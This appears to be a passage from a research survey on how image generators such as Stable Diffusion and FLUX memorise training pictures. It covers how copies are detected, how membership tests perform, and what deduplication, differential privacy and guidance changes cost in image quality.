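Yarkoni and colleagues then tried phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three newer models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [schnell] and Midjourney 6.1. All three produced some memorised templates, but less than the older models did. The paper shows examples next to the shop photographs but gives no counts, so a rate can't be calculated for any of the three.

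The team also found fainter traces of training pictures in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Older models had reproduced an Amazon photograph of a round beach towel. When prompted with the full product description, Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a distorted scene with a person in a recognisably similar pose.

The researchers asked 70 volunteers to check their labels for 56 source photographs. For each question, volunteers saw a source and two outputs made from the same prompt with different noise, and said which outputs, if any, contained copied elements. Their answers supported the researchers' labels. However, the volunteers came from the researchers' own networks, and the paper doesn't report results for the newer models separately.

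The volunteers could confirm a resemblance but not its cause. Photographs of beach towels look alike anyway, and a prompt that describes a picture will tend to produce something similar. Majhi and Bagchi measured this effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by testing whether outputs resembled their own source more than they resembled random pictures. The test gave 596 false alarms among 2,365 controls.

When an output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 resembles a photograph, a researcher can look for that photograph in LAION. Outsiders can't check Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.1 this way because their training pictures are undisclosed. A similar pose could be a coincidence, but a match in many arbitrary details, such as the furniture and its exact arrangement, is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the photograph or a variant of it.

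### Famous pictures and films

*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 [schnell] with prompts that nobody had tuned to an older model, the titles of 767 well-known works. Of these, 374 have one standard image, such as a painting or an album cover, and 393 are films or series. "The Dark Side of the Moon", for example, typically produces a prism and a rainbow, as on the 1973 album cover, rather than the moon.

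Each model made ten pictures per title. If an output was recognisable as the work, a program cut it into 16 squares and counted how many closely matched some part of the reference images. The table gives the average share of matching squares.

| Model | Still images | Films and series |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 26.3% | 28.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 25.4% | 19.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 16.5% | 28.1% |
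| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 10.8% | 24.5% |
| Google's Imagen 4 | 28.1% | 21.2% |

On still images, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 copied clearly less than Stable Diffusion 2. The gap was almost the same for the 110 works that all five models made recognisable, so differences in which works were recognisable do not explain it. On films and series, Stable Diffusion 3 copied about as much as Stable Diffusion 2. Imagen 4 was released well after both Stable Diffusion models but had the highest copying score on still images, so a later release date does not guarantee less copying.

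In a test on 1,000 pairs of still images, the score correlated fairly well (0.71) with people's ratings of reuse. But famous works are a special case, because the web contains many versions of them and a user who types the title may want something close to the original. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models would reproduce a wedding picture that appeared online once.

### The padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4

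Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced some of the copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the filler that follows a short prompt in the model's text input.

The CLIP text encoder always outputs 77 sets of numbers, one for each token. Shorter prompts need padding, and the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads them with copies of the marker that ends the text. CLIP is trained so that only this marker's output summarises the whole text. For a short prompt, the image network therefore receives nearly the same summary dozens of times. All the memorised prompts reported in earlier studies were shorter than 40 tokens, which leaves room for more than 30 copies.

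Kim and No collected 458 prompts that each reproduced a single training picture regardless of the starting noise. They blanked parts of the encoded text and used SSCD to compare the new outputs with the original ones.

| Part blanked | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| The end marker itself | 0.95 |
| The words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| The padding | 0.07 |
| The end marker and the padding | 0.04 |

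The model still made something close to the memorised picture without the encoded words, but made a different picture without the padding. Replacing the padding with exclamation marks cut the similarity to 0.14 and barely affected quality on ordinary prompts. This stops a reproduction but doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps what it has memorised.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different version of CLIP, which pads prompts with exclamation marks. Webster's lists of memorised prompts include 86 that return the picture belonging to the caption for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, and 4 for the second. Kim and No attribute the drop to the padding rather than to the removal of duplicates from the training set. Their experiment on version 1.4 supports this, but comparing the two generations cannot settle the point because the text encoder and the training data also changed.

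The number of prompts that return a template hardly changed between the two lists, from 219 to 215. Majhi and Bagchi found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 2. They could not confirm a single copy when they checked each prompt against the source picture that matched its caption, but 189 of 197 prompts tested positive when they looked for shared templates. A search for whole pictures alone would therefore have made Stable Diffusion 2 look almost free of copying. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for image models, found more memorisation in later Stable Diffusion models than in earlier ones, with the most in version 2.

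It is unclear whether padding matters in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Both have more than one text encoder, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 depends on a single CLIP encoder. Kim and No tested neither family, explaining that they stayed with version 1.4 because the newer models had "not yet been systematically examined for memorization".

### Fewer copies, or fewer searches?

Far fewer copies of training pictures are known for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX than for Stable Diffusion 1.4. One explanation is that the newer models memorise less. There is good reason to expect this of Stable Diffusion 3, because Stability AI removed near-duplicates and mixed synthetic captions with the original ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli et al., 2023) found that more varied captions greatly reduce copying, even when the pictures remain heavily duplicated.

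The rival explanation is that researchers have searched the newer models less, and they certainly have. Specialists still work mostly on the older models, for which they have lists of prompts known to produce copies. *Broken Memories* (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 as its pretrained models. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0, and *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, November 2026) tested 1.4, 2.1, RealisticVision and a small transformer that takes no prompts.

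De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic made 7,670 pictures per model, while Carlini and colleagues made 175 million. If Carlini and colleagues had tried only 767 of their captions, they would have found 0.2 strict copies on average, and about four such searches in five would have found none. A small test that finds no exact copies in a newer model is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

Yarkoni and colleagues' comparison is also biased because they chose phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If another model had also memorised templates for 43 of the 108 phrases, but a random 43, only about 17 of the chosen phrases would work on it, and it would look much safer than it was. The real overlap is probably larger, since the models may have learned from many of the same shops. But the team did find that DeepFloyd IF, a model from about the same time, produced templates that Stable Diffusion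 1.4 had not.

Small changes in wording can also hide what a model has learned. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic replaced one word of a title with a synonym, such as "The Shriek" for "The Scream", all five models became less likely to produce the famous image. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that extraction is an imperfect measure of memorisation, because it can prove that a model memorised something but not that it didn't.

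The test with famous titles is the better evidence for a real decline because it avoids the bias in the choice of phrases. Given this test and the changes to the training data, Stable Diffusion 3 probably copies well-known still images less than Stable Diffusion 2 did. The evidence is weaker for FLUX.1, whose data preparation is undisclosed, and for shop templates, which a search for duplicates can miss. Neither study tested FLUX.1 [dev], FLUX.2 or FLUX 3.

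Researchers could search the newer models without knowing their training captions, because Sharma and Martiniani's method needs no prompt. It adds a large amount of noise to a picture, has the model remove it, and repeats this thousands of times. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, one run settled on a room with a yellow chair and stayed there for more than 2,000 rounds. A reverse image search found shops that paste different artworks onto the same room, and Somepalli and colleagues had already traced the scene to duplicated pictures in LAION. The method requires control over the noise, which anyone who downloads public weights has. However, Sharma and Martiniani applied it only to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a small model trained on CIFAR-10.

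## Can anyone tell whether a given picture was used in training?

The published tests do little better than guessing whether a particular picture was among the hundreds of millions used to train a model. They work much better on small rectified-flow models. On some mid-sized models, researchers can tell that a whole collection of pictures was used in training even when they can't tell whether any one of them was.

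A photographer may want to know whether a developer trained on their picture even if it never appears in a model's output, but neither Stability AI nor Black Forest Labs publishes a list to check. Membership inference instead tests the model for signs that the picture was used. It relies on the fact that networks tend to make slightly smaller errors on pictures they were trained on. A regulator could use the same kind of test to check what a developer has declared about its data.

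### How to score a test

A membership test gives each picture a score. To evaluate the test, researchers take a model whose training set they know, score pictures from inside and outside that set, and usually report two figures.

AUC is the chance that the test scores a random training picture as more likely to have been used in training than a random outside picture. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is a stricter measure. Researchers set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags only 1% of outside pictures, then measure the share of training pictures it flags. Random guessing would flag 1% of them.

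A test can have a fairly high AUC and still identify very few training pictures. Small differences anywhere in the range of scores can raise the AUC, but a picture can safely be identified as training data only if its score is one that pictures outside the training set almost never get. An early version of Rao and Moyer's test had an AUC of 75.1% on CIFAR-10 but identified only 3.1% of the training pictures.

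Suppose the photographer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used the wedding picture. A positive result from that test raises the probability to about 75%, because the test is about three times as likely to flag a picture that was used in training as one that wasn't. If the photographer's initial estimate is 1%, a positive result raises it only to about 3%.

### A test for rectified flow

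Rao and Moyer's full test scores a picture x₀ as follows:

1. Choose a timestep t and mix the picture with five different noise samples, exactly as in training.
2. Have the network predict the velocity for each of the five mixtures, and average the predictions.
3. Add the picture to this average, and take the squared size of what is left.
4. Divide by the number of bytes the picture takes up as a JPEG file.

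score = ‖x₀ + average of v(z, t)‖² ÷ JPEG size

The true velocity is ε − x₀, and the noise ε averages roughly zero. A network that had memorized the picture perfectly would therefore predict −x₀ on average, and the sum in step 3 would be close to zero, so a low score suggests that the picture was used in training.

This score did worse than simply checking the prediction against the known noise when it used one noise sample, but better when it was averaged over two or more.

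The division in step 4 corrects for the picture's complexity, using JPEG size as an estimate that is quick to compute. Without this correction, a network predicts aplain blue sky it has never seen better than a crowded street it was trained on. Among CIFAR-10 pictures outside the training set, the uncorrected score had a correlation of 0.83 with compressed size, so it largely measured complexity.

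For each dataset, Rao and Moyer trained on half of a balanced sample and kept the other half out of training for comparison. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Training pictures | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, corrected | Caught, uncorrected | Caught, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (25,000) | 75.1% | 84.9% | 3.1% | 27.9% |
| SVHN (20,000) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 1.5% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet (50,000) | 76.4% | 93.0% | 5.3% | 50.0% |

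The correction raised the AUC moderately but multiplied the share of training pictures detected by about ten. If the corrected CIFAR-10 test flagged the photographer's picture, the probability that it was used in training would rise from 50% to about 97%, or from 1% to about 22%. A negative result would be much less informative. Because the test misses 72% of training pictures, a negative result would lower a 50% probability only to about 42%.

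These three models worked directly on pixels. Rao and Moyer also trained a model on the latents of 3,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Working on latents is closer to how Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX work. The AUC reached 85.3%, but they don't report the share of training pictures identified at a 1% false-positive rate. The JPEG correction, the step that helped most, doesn't apply to latents and would need a replacement.

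The small models were also trained on each picture far more times. Training on CIFAR-10 took 500,000 steps. Even with one picture per step, each picture would have been used 20 times, and training steps normally use many pictures at once. In the large Stable Diffusion 3 runs, each picture may have been used about twice.

### Where on the line the signal is strongest

On the COCO model, the AUC of the uncorrected test peaked at t = 0.5. It was 64.4% at t = 0.2 and 59.1% at t = 0.9, where the input is nearly all noise.

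Halfway between picture and noise, the covariance between the input and the velocity (the difference between noise and picture) is zero if the two vary equally. Similarly, the total of two dice gives no hint about which die is higher, since a seven could be a six and a one or a one and a six. Without such a hint, the network relies on finer structure, some of it specific to particular training pictures. Nearer either end, picture or noise dominates the mixture, so a simple rule that works for any picture gives part of the answer.

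To check this explanation, Rao and Moyer compared the network's predictions with those of the best linear rule. The network's predictions were further from the rule's on training pictures than on pictures outside the training set, and this difference was largest between t = 0.45 and t = 0.55.

Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters, in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, derived a formula for the peak. If each number in the latents has variance P and each number in the noise has variance N, the covariance between the input and the velocity is tN − (1 − t)P. It is zero at

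t* = P/(P + N)

With equal variances, t* is 0.5. If the latents had four times the variance of the noise, t* would be 0.8, since it takes more noise to balance them. Real latents contain numbers that vary by different amounts and rise and fall together. P and N then become covariance matrices, and the formula becomes

t* = [tr(P²) + tr(PN)] / tr((P + N)²)

where tr means "add up the diagonal". This is where the linear link between input and velocity is weakest overall. Sesmat and colleagues proved that the signal peaks there only for a linear model and uncorrelated, bell-shaped data, and tested the rest by experiment.

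Most of their experiments used music. For piano recordings the formula predicted a peak at 0.48, and they found it between 0.4 and 0.5. It also worked for two music collections that were more varied. For CelebA faces it predicted 0.55, but the peak was between 0.3 and 0.4. They attribute the error to strong correlations within the face latents.

Rao and Moyer assumed that latents are nearly uncorrelated, and in their COCO experiment, which used the same autoencoder, the peak was at the midpoint. The difference may come from the pictures, because portraits resemble each other far more than street scenes and kitchens do. For pictures, the midpoint is a reasonable first guess at where to test, but the peak isn't always there.

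### Did Stable Diffusion 3 practise most where the signal is strongest?

On the piano recordings, Sesmat and colleagues compared even sampling with the kind of middle-heavy sampling used for Stable Diffusion 3. They measured the gap

(outside error − training error) / (outside error + training error)

The model's error was higher on unfamiliar recordings than on training recordings, by at most 0.06 (about 13%) with even sampling and 0.09 (about 20%) with middle-heavy sampling.

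Stability AI's logit-normal rule puts about 73% of training steps in the middle half of the line between image and noise, where these experiments found the strongest traces of training pictures. Sesmat and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between training efficiency and privacy.

For Stable Diffusion 3, the trade-off is an inference and may not hold for all of the training. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, the resolution shift moves the centre of the distribution from 0.5 to 0.75. If training otherwise kept the same rule, only about 49% of steps would fall in the middle half, slightly fewer than with even sampling. Any extra traces would more likely come from the earlier, low-resolution stage, when the model also trained longer on the full collection.

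Sesmat and colleagues found that the signal grew with model size but weakened with more training data. The peak gap doubled from 0.06 to 0.12 as they enlarged their model from 140 million to 880 million parameters. In their linear theory, the signal shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples. The largest Stable Diffusion 3 model has about nine times the parameters of their largest, but it was trained on a vastly bigger collection. They leave the net effect at the scale of Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX as an open question.

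Their own test uses the whole curve, measuring the error at 11 noise levels with 100 noise samples at each and feeding the results to a small classifier. The AUC was 91% on the piano recordings but only 65% on CelebA faces, where the test caught 15% of the training images at a looser limit of 5% false positives. They had stopped training when the error on held-out examples stopped improving, which is the usual guard against overfitting. But the traces had been building up since the first passes through the data, while that error was still falling, so a developer who watches only the usual training curves would miss them.

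### Large released models

In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) suspected that earlier successes in identifying training pictures came from flawed comparisons. Many researchers had tested models trained hundreds of times over on a small set of pictures. Others had tested a large model but taken the pictures not used in training from a different source, so a test could succeed by telling the two sources apart.

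Researchers ran three established tests for whether a picture was used in training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on roughly 600 million LAION pictures, about once each. All three tests use the model's prediction errors. The researchers ran them first with pictures from outside the training set taken from COCO, and then with ones taken from LAION itself.

| Test | AUC, outside pictures from COCO | Caught | AUC, outside pictures from LAION | Caught |
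|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 69.9% | 28.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |
| PIA | 76.2% | 31.2% | 53.5% | 1.3% |
| PFAMI | 58.7% | 21.2% | 51.0% | 1.6% |

In a fair comparison, all three performed close to chance. Liang and You also trained an ordinary image classifier without using Stable Diffusion. On pictures from the COCO comparison that it had not been trained on, the classifier recognised 90% of Stable Diffusion's training pictures and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. The apparent evidence of membership therefore came mostly from differences in how LAION and COCO pictures look.

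More elaborate tests, which train a classifier on the model's internal gradients, perfectly separated the two LAION groups on the pictures used to build the tests. On new pictures, they wrongly identified about 27% of the pictures that were not in the training data as training pictures.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an ordinary diffusion model, and Liang and You's benchmark has no test designed for rectified flow, so their result doesn't prove that pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 3 can't be identified. But it shows that tests can perform much worse on a large model than on small ones, and that comparing training pictures with the wrong outside pictures is worthless.

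The same experiment is hard to run on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. Researchers need pictures known to be in the training set and similar ones known not to be, and the developers have published neither.

### Testing a whole collection

Photographers and picture agencies usually own many pictures, so they can combine weak evidence from each one. Suppose training pictures score on average only a tenth of a standard deviation higher than pictures outside the training set. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUC is about 53%, which is roughly what Liang and You measured and is useless for judging a single picture. With n pictures in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. With 1,100 pictures in each group, that is 0.043, so a real difference of 0.1 is significant at about the 1% level.

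Dataset inference builds on this. In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) start with one published and one unpublished set of pictures from the same owner. They compute several membership scores for each picture and train a simple model on part of both sets to combine the scores. They apply this model to the remaining pictures and use a t-test to check whether the published ones score higher on average. If a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, they conclude that the developer used the published set in training.

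They tried this on eight models trained on ImageNet or COCO. The best existing single-picture test caught at most 5.6% of training pictures at a 1% false positive rate. When pictures were tested as a group, 70 were enough to detect training use in one COCO model, while five ImageNet models that take a category as input required between 1,000 and 6,000. The larger the training set, the more pictures the owner needed. The method often still worked when the developer had used only part of the published set. When neither set had been in the training data, it correctly found no significant difference.

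That last check used random draws from a single dataset, and an artist can't easily put together a similar comparison. Dubiński and colleagues suggest comparing against unpublished works or sketches. But photographers tend to publish their best shots, and a sketch looks different from a finished painting. Such a comparison could repeat the COCO mistake and make a developer appear to have trained on works it never used.

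Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to estimate, without unpublished pictures, what share of a collection the developer used. They use a different type of generator to make a variation of each picture, and treat the variations as pictures that weren't used in training. Generated pictures contain faint artefacts, so the researchers also pass the originals through that generator's autoencoder to give them similar artefacts.

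On four models that build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes text, the estimates for 1,000 pictures were off by 6 to 13 percentage points on average. On DiT-RF-XL, a diffusion-type model with 4.1 billion parameters whose "RF" probably stands for rectified flow, they were off by 22 to 28 points. When real outside pictures replaced the artificial comparison set, the error on that model fell to 7 to 10 points. The model evidently carries a usable signal about its ImageNet training pictures, and the weakness is in the artificial comparison set.

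Łapacz and colleagues left out the case where the developer had used none of the pictures, which they consider a task for dataset inference. Their results therefore don't show how often the method would wrongly report that such a developer had used some of them, which is the error a court would worry about most.

### Testing through a service

All these tests need the network's predictions at chosen noise levels, which FLUX.1 [pro] and other models available only as a service don't provide. *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only a service's function for making variations of a picture.

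Bohacek and Farid (2025) use a similar method in *GenAI Confessions*. They give the model a picture and its caption, then generate new versions at several strength settings, so that the results range from nearly unchanged to almost entirely new. If the model was trained on the picture, the new versions should stay closer to it than they otherwise would.

Bohacek and Farid took 100 photographs of street scenes around San Francisco and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them for another 100 steps. Their test detected 74% of these photographs at a 1% false positive rate. Reworded captions weakened the effect but didn't remove it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the test detected 90% of 74 pictures that Carlini and colleagues had already shown the model had memorised. For Midjourney 6, Bohacek and Farid had only ten pictures, also apparently memorised.

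None of these results covers an ordinary picture that appeared only once or twice among the billion used to train a large model. In the Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney experiments, the pictures not used in training were AI-generated, so they may have differed from the real training pictures in other ways. The 74% result is more useful to an illustrator who suspects that someone has trained a downloaded model further on their work, since that kind of training also uses a small collection.

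On FLUX.1 Kontext the method would face another obstacle, because that model's edits should stay close to any uploaded picture, familiar or not.

### What a positive result would prove

Liang and You consider it unrealistic to use membership tests in copyright cases. They point out that the tests are unreliable and that a claimant has to show similarity between the model's output and the protected work, which a yes-or-no answer about training doesn't establish. The second argument fits disputes about outputs. It is weaker where the complaint is that the developer copied the picture to train on it, because the picture's presence in the training set is then the fact in dispute.

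Dubiński and colleagues designed their method for legal proceedings, with a neutral third party running the test. Even a sound positive result would suggest only that the model had learned from the picture or something very close to it. It wouldn't show where the developer got the picture, because a repost, a licensed copy from an agency and a file taken from the photographer's own website would all leave much the same trace.

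The European Commission's AI Office depends less on such tests than a photographer does, because it can demand documents from developers. If a developer has kept its training files, searching them for a picture would be far more conclusive than any test score. A membership test could still help where the files are gone or the records look incomplete. A large agency with thousands of comparable unpublished pictures could supply one much more easily than the wedding photographer could.

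## What can developers do to reduce copying, and what does it cost?

Models are most likely to copy pictures that appear many times in the training set, so developers usually start by removing duplicates. They can also change how they train the model, alter the trained model's weights, or adjust the program that generates pictures. Changes to that program help only while the developer controls how people run the model.

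### Removing duplicates before training

A program can find exact duplicates by comparing files, but it would miss a resized copy of the wedding picture because that is a different file. Esser and colleagues therefore used SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, to turn each picture into a list of numbers that changes little when someone makes small edits to the picture.

Stability AI's team sorted the fingerprints into 16,000 clusters and compared pictures only within each cluster. Comparing every pair in a collection of a billion pictures would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, and clusters of equal size cut this by a factor of 16,000. The program goes through the pictures one at a time and removes all others in the cluster whose similarity to the current picture is above a threshold. It misses near-duplicates in different clusters. A lower threshold removes more copies but also more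 pictures that merely look alike, so the team tried several thresholds on 1,000 random clusters before choosing four for the final run.

They tested the method by comparing two models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained one on data with only exact duplicates removed and the other on data with near-duplicates removed as well. They then searched each model for copies much as Carlini and colleagues had searched Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating 500 pictures from each caption of the 350,000 most duplicated training examples. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies by a factor of five.

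That is a large effect for a measure that doesn't slow down generation. But about a fifth of the suspected copies remained. The models were also small, trained for this test, and older in design than Stable Diffusion 3. The team searched only among the most duplicated pictures, where deduplication should help most.

The test also couldn't show whether deduplication stops a model from learning shop templates. The program divided each output into 16 tiles and matched two outputs only if every tile was similar, so two T-shirt pictures with the same fashion model but different prints would not match. Deduplication can miss templates for much the same reason. Among the pictures linked to known memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 2, Majhi and Bagchi found a group of 65 showing one room with different floorings. They grouped pictures at a similarity of 0.5, and a stricter threshold could leave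 many of the 65 in a training set. Yarkoni and colleagues found templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so if Stability AI cleaned that model's data in the same way, some templates probably remained in it.

### Training only on licensed pictures

Developers can also train only on pictures they have permission to use. The image generator in Databricks' California disclosure, for example, was trained on pictures licensed from Shutterstock. Developers who do this have to pay for the pictures and get a smaller collection than the web offers.

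A model can memorise a licensed photograph as easily as an unlicensed one, and a picture agency may hold dozens of nearly identical frames from one photo shoot. Developers who license their data therefore still need to remove duplicates. With licensed data, the owner of any copied picture has at least agreed to the training, though perhaps not to copies in the output. Artists' opt-outs reduce copying only if the developer finds and removes every version of the picture.

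### Choosing different timesteps

In small rectified-flow models, the traces of individual training pictures are strongest around t = 0.5. Rao and Moyer therefore trained less often on the middle of the line and more often near its ends, with the density

p(t) = α / (2(1 − e^(−α))) × (e^(−αt) + e^(−α(1−t)))

This curve is U-shaped, and a larger α makes it steeper. With α = 4, about 32% of training steps fall between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, compared with 50% under even sampling and 73% under Stable Diffusion 3's basic rule.

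Rao and Moyer trained models using the U-shaped rule with α = 2 and α = 4 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and TinyImageNet. The AUC of their membership test rose more slowly during training than with even sampling, while FID stayed the same or improved. The change needs no extra computation. Early stopping can't achieve the same result, because models trained with even sampling had already memorised a moderate amount by the time FID levelled off. However, Rao and Moyer measured how well a test could recognise training pictures, and didn't count copies in the output. The rule also only slows memorisation, so a model that trains for long enough could still memorise just as much.

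Stability AI did the opposite for Stable Diffusion 3 because training more on the middle timesteps improved the pictures. Its 61-way comparison included a family of timestep rules with a setting s, where positive values favour the middle and negative values favour the ends. Of the seven values tried, from −1 to 1.75, the best two were 1.29 and 1.75, which both strongly favour the middle. A U-shaped rule would therefore probably reduce image quality somewhat in text-to-image models, although it didn't on Rao and Moyer's small pictures. Nobody has published a test of the rule on a model as large as Stable Diffusion 3, so the size of the loss, and of any benefit, is unknown.

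### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only measure here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one picture can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one picture. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in A) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in A) + δ

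Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of pictures outside the training set can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of training pictures. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

The privacy guarantee applies to each record separately. If ten websites repost the wedding picture and the developer collects all ten copies, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record weakens to ε = 10 for the picture. Private training therefore also depends on deduplication.

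The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step. The program calculates separately how each picture would move the weights, shortens any movement longer than a limit C, adds the movements together, and adds random noise in proportion to C. The noise hides whether any one picture was in the training data, but it also obscures much of what the model should learn.

A rough calculation shows that in a large model, the noise added for privacy can far exceed what the training pictures contribute. If the program adds noise at level C to each of 8 billion weights, the total noise has a length of about 89,000 × C. Each picture can contribute at most C, so the 4,096 pictures in one of Stable Diffusion 3's training steps can contribute at most 4,096 × C. Noise partly cancels out over many steps, so private training isn't hopeless, but every additional step uses up more of the privacy budget.

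Published results come from much smaller models. *DPImageBench* (2025), a comparison of private image generators, used diffusion networks of about 3.8 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model. It found that their pictures were useful for training other programs but could lack realistic textures, colours and fine detail. In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025), a model trained on 3 million bedroom pictures with ε = 0.5 could produce only severely distorted colours. A weaker form of privacy, which relied on blurred versions of the pictures being public, gave sharp pictures of bedrooms with an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without privacy.

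In *StraightDP*, Che, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for a more efficient method for rectified flow. Near the noise end of the line, the best velocity depends mostly on the average picture in a category, and one picture barely changes an average. They therefore used part of the privacy budget to publish slightly noisy averages once, and the rest for DP-SGD at the cleaner timesteps, where individual detail matters.

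They tested this on handwritten digits by training a classifier on the generated digits and checking it on real ones. At ε = 1, ordinary DP-SGD gave 21% accuracy, where guessing gives about 10%. The averages alone gave 76%, but the digits looked like blurred prototypes (FID 237). The best version of the full method reached 81% with an FID of 56.

Che and colleagues also used private averages of flower photographs to steer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium without changing its weights, which worked better than privately training a small add-on. This protects the flower photographs but not the pictures Stability AI had already used to train the model. Digits and flowers are far easier to learn than a billion varied web pictures, so no published method yet makes private training practical for a general image model.

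### Changing how the model generates

If a model has already memorised a picture, the developer can try to stop the model from reproducing it. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists methods including randomly changing the prompt, adjusting its encoded form, and delaying or reversing guidance. Kim and No also adjust the encoded prompt, by replacing the padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

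Many of these methods first check whether the prompt is likely to cause copying. The program runs the network with and without the prompt and measures how far apart the two predictions are. For memorised prompts the gap is unusually large, often from the first step. If it exceeds a threshold, the program changes the prompt.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*, asked a language model for up to 25 rewordings and used the first with a small enough gap. "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast", a prompt known to return a training picture, became "The Empowered Business Woman's Podcast". They also changed the guidance formula to

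guided prediction = f(original) + s × (f(reworded) − f(original))

where f is the network's prediction for a prompt and s is the guidance strength. Ordinary guidance moves away from the prediction without a prompt. This version moves away from the prediction that leads to the memorised picture.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method produced fewer copies than earlier methods while matching the user's prompt equally well. Each rewording took about 0.9 seconds and cost about $0.02, so a prompt that needed all 25 would take over 20 seconds and cost about 50 cents. A low threshold changes many harmless prompts, while a high one lets memorised pictures through, because the program generates the picture as usual whenever the check misses a risky prompt.

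Developers would have to adapt the method for FLUX.1 [dev], because guidance distillation has merged the two runs of the network into one. The copying that researchers have found in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 is of templates, and the method may also work less well on these than on copies of whole pictures. When *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) compared several such remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, the existing ones all did worse on templates.

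A developer who still has the training pictures can steer away from them directly. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, used the exact velocity formula that would return training pictures, but pushed in the opposite direction:

new velocity = v + λ(v − v_copy), where λ = αr / (1 + α − αr)

Here v is the model's own velocity, v_copy is the velocity from the exact formula, and α sets the overall strength. The ratio r measures how typical the current noisy picture is of a path to a training picture, relative to how typical it is of the model's output in general. With α = 1, the push λ is 0.05 at r = 0.1, but 3 at r = 1.5, and it grows without limit as r approaches 2. The program therefore hardly interferes until the picture gets close to a copy.

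They tested this on a rectified-flow model trained on ImageNet. For each category they tested, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept the 600 starting noises that led closest to a training picture. From these noises, the original model reproduced even the training pictures' borders and watermarks. The new method removed them and kept the category recognisable. At a similar level of protection, it had an FID of 2.03, against 7.41 for a rival method.

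The program needs the training pictures every time it generates something. That is manageable for one ImageNet category, but a billion latents of Stable Diffusion 3's size would take up about 500 terabytes at two bytes per number. A company could instead steer the model away from a short list of pictures, such as those its users have complained about. If the model is downloadable, the company would have to send the protected pictures, or at least their latents, along with the weights.

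### Removing concepts from the weights

Developers can also train a finished model to forget a named subject, such as a cartoon character, but its other pictures tend to get worse as the list of subjects grows. In *Unconsciously Forget*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid needing such a list. They switched off as much of FLUX.1 as they could while keeping its pictures for 256 ordinary prompts nearly the same. They hoped the parts not needed for ordinary pictures would include those that draw protected characters.

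The researchers then prompted the model for characters, films and celebrities, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether protected content was still visible. FID measures image quality on everyday scenes.

| Model | Anime | Comics | Films | Celebrities | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 68.7% | 42.6% | 37.1% | 43.2% | 32.0 |
| Medium removal | 30.3% | 10.2% | 23.3% | 17.4% | 32.4 |
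| Strong removal | 16.3% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 38.9 |
| Strong removal, then retraining | 18.2% | 11.2% | 18.5% | 7.4% | 31.5 |

At the medium removal setting, Jin and colleagues switched off 9.5% of the model parts they could control. This barely affected images of everyday scenes, but quality fell on prompts from LAION, where the FID rose from 42.1 to 50.9, so the loss of quality depends on the prompt. The strong setting also erased some harmless subjects.

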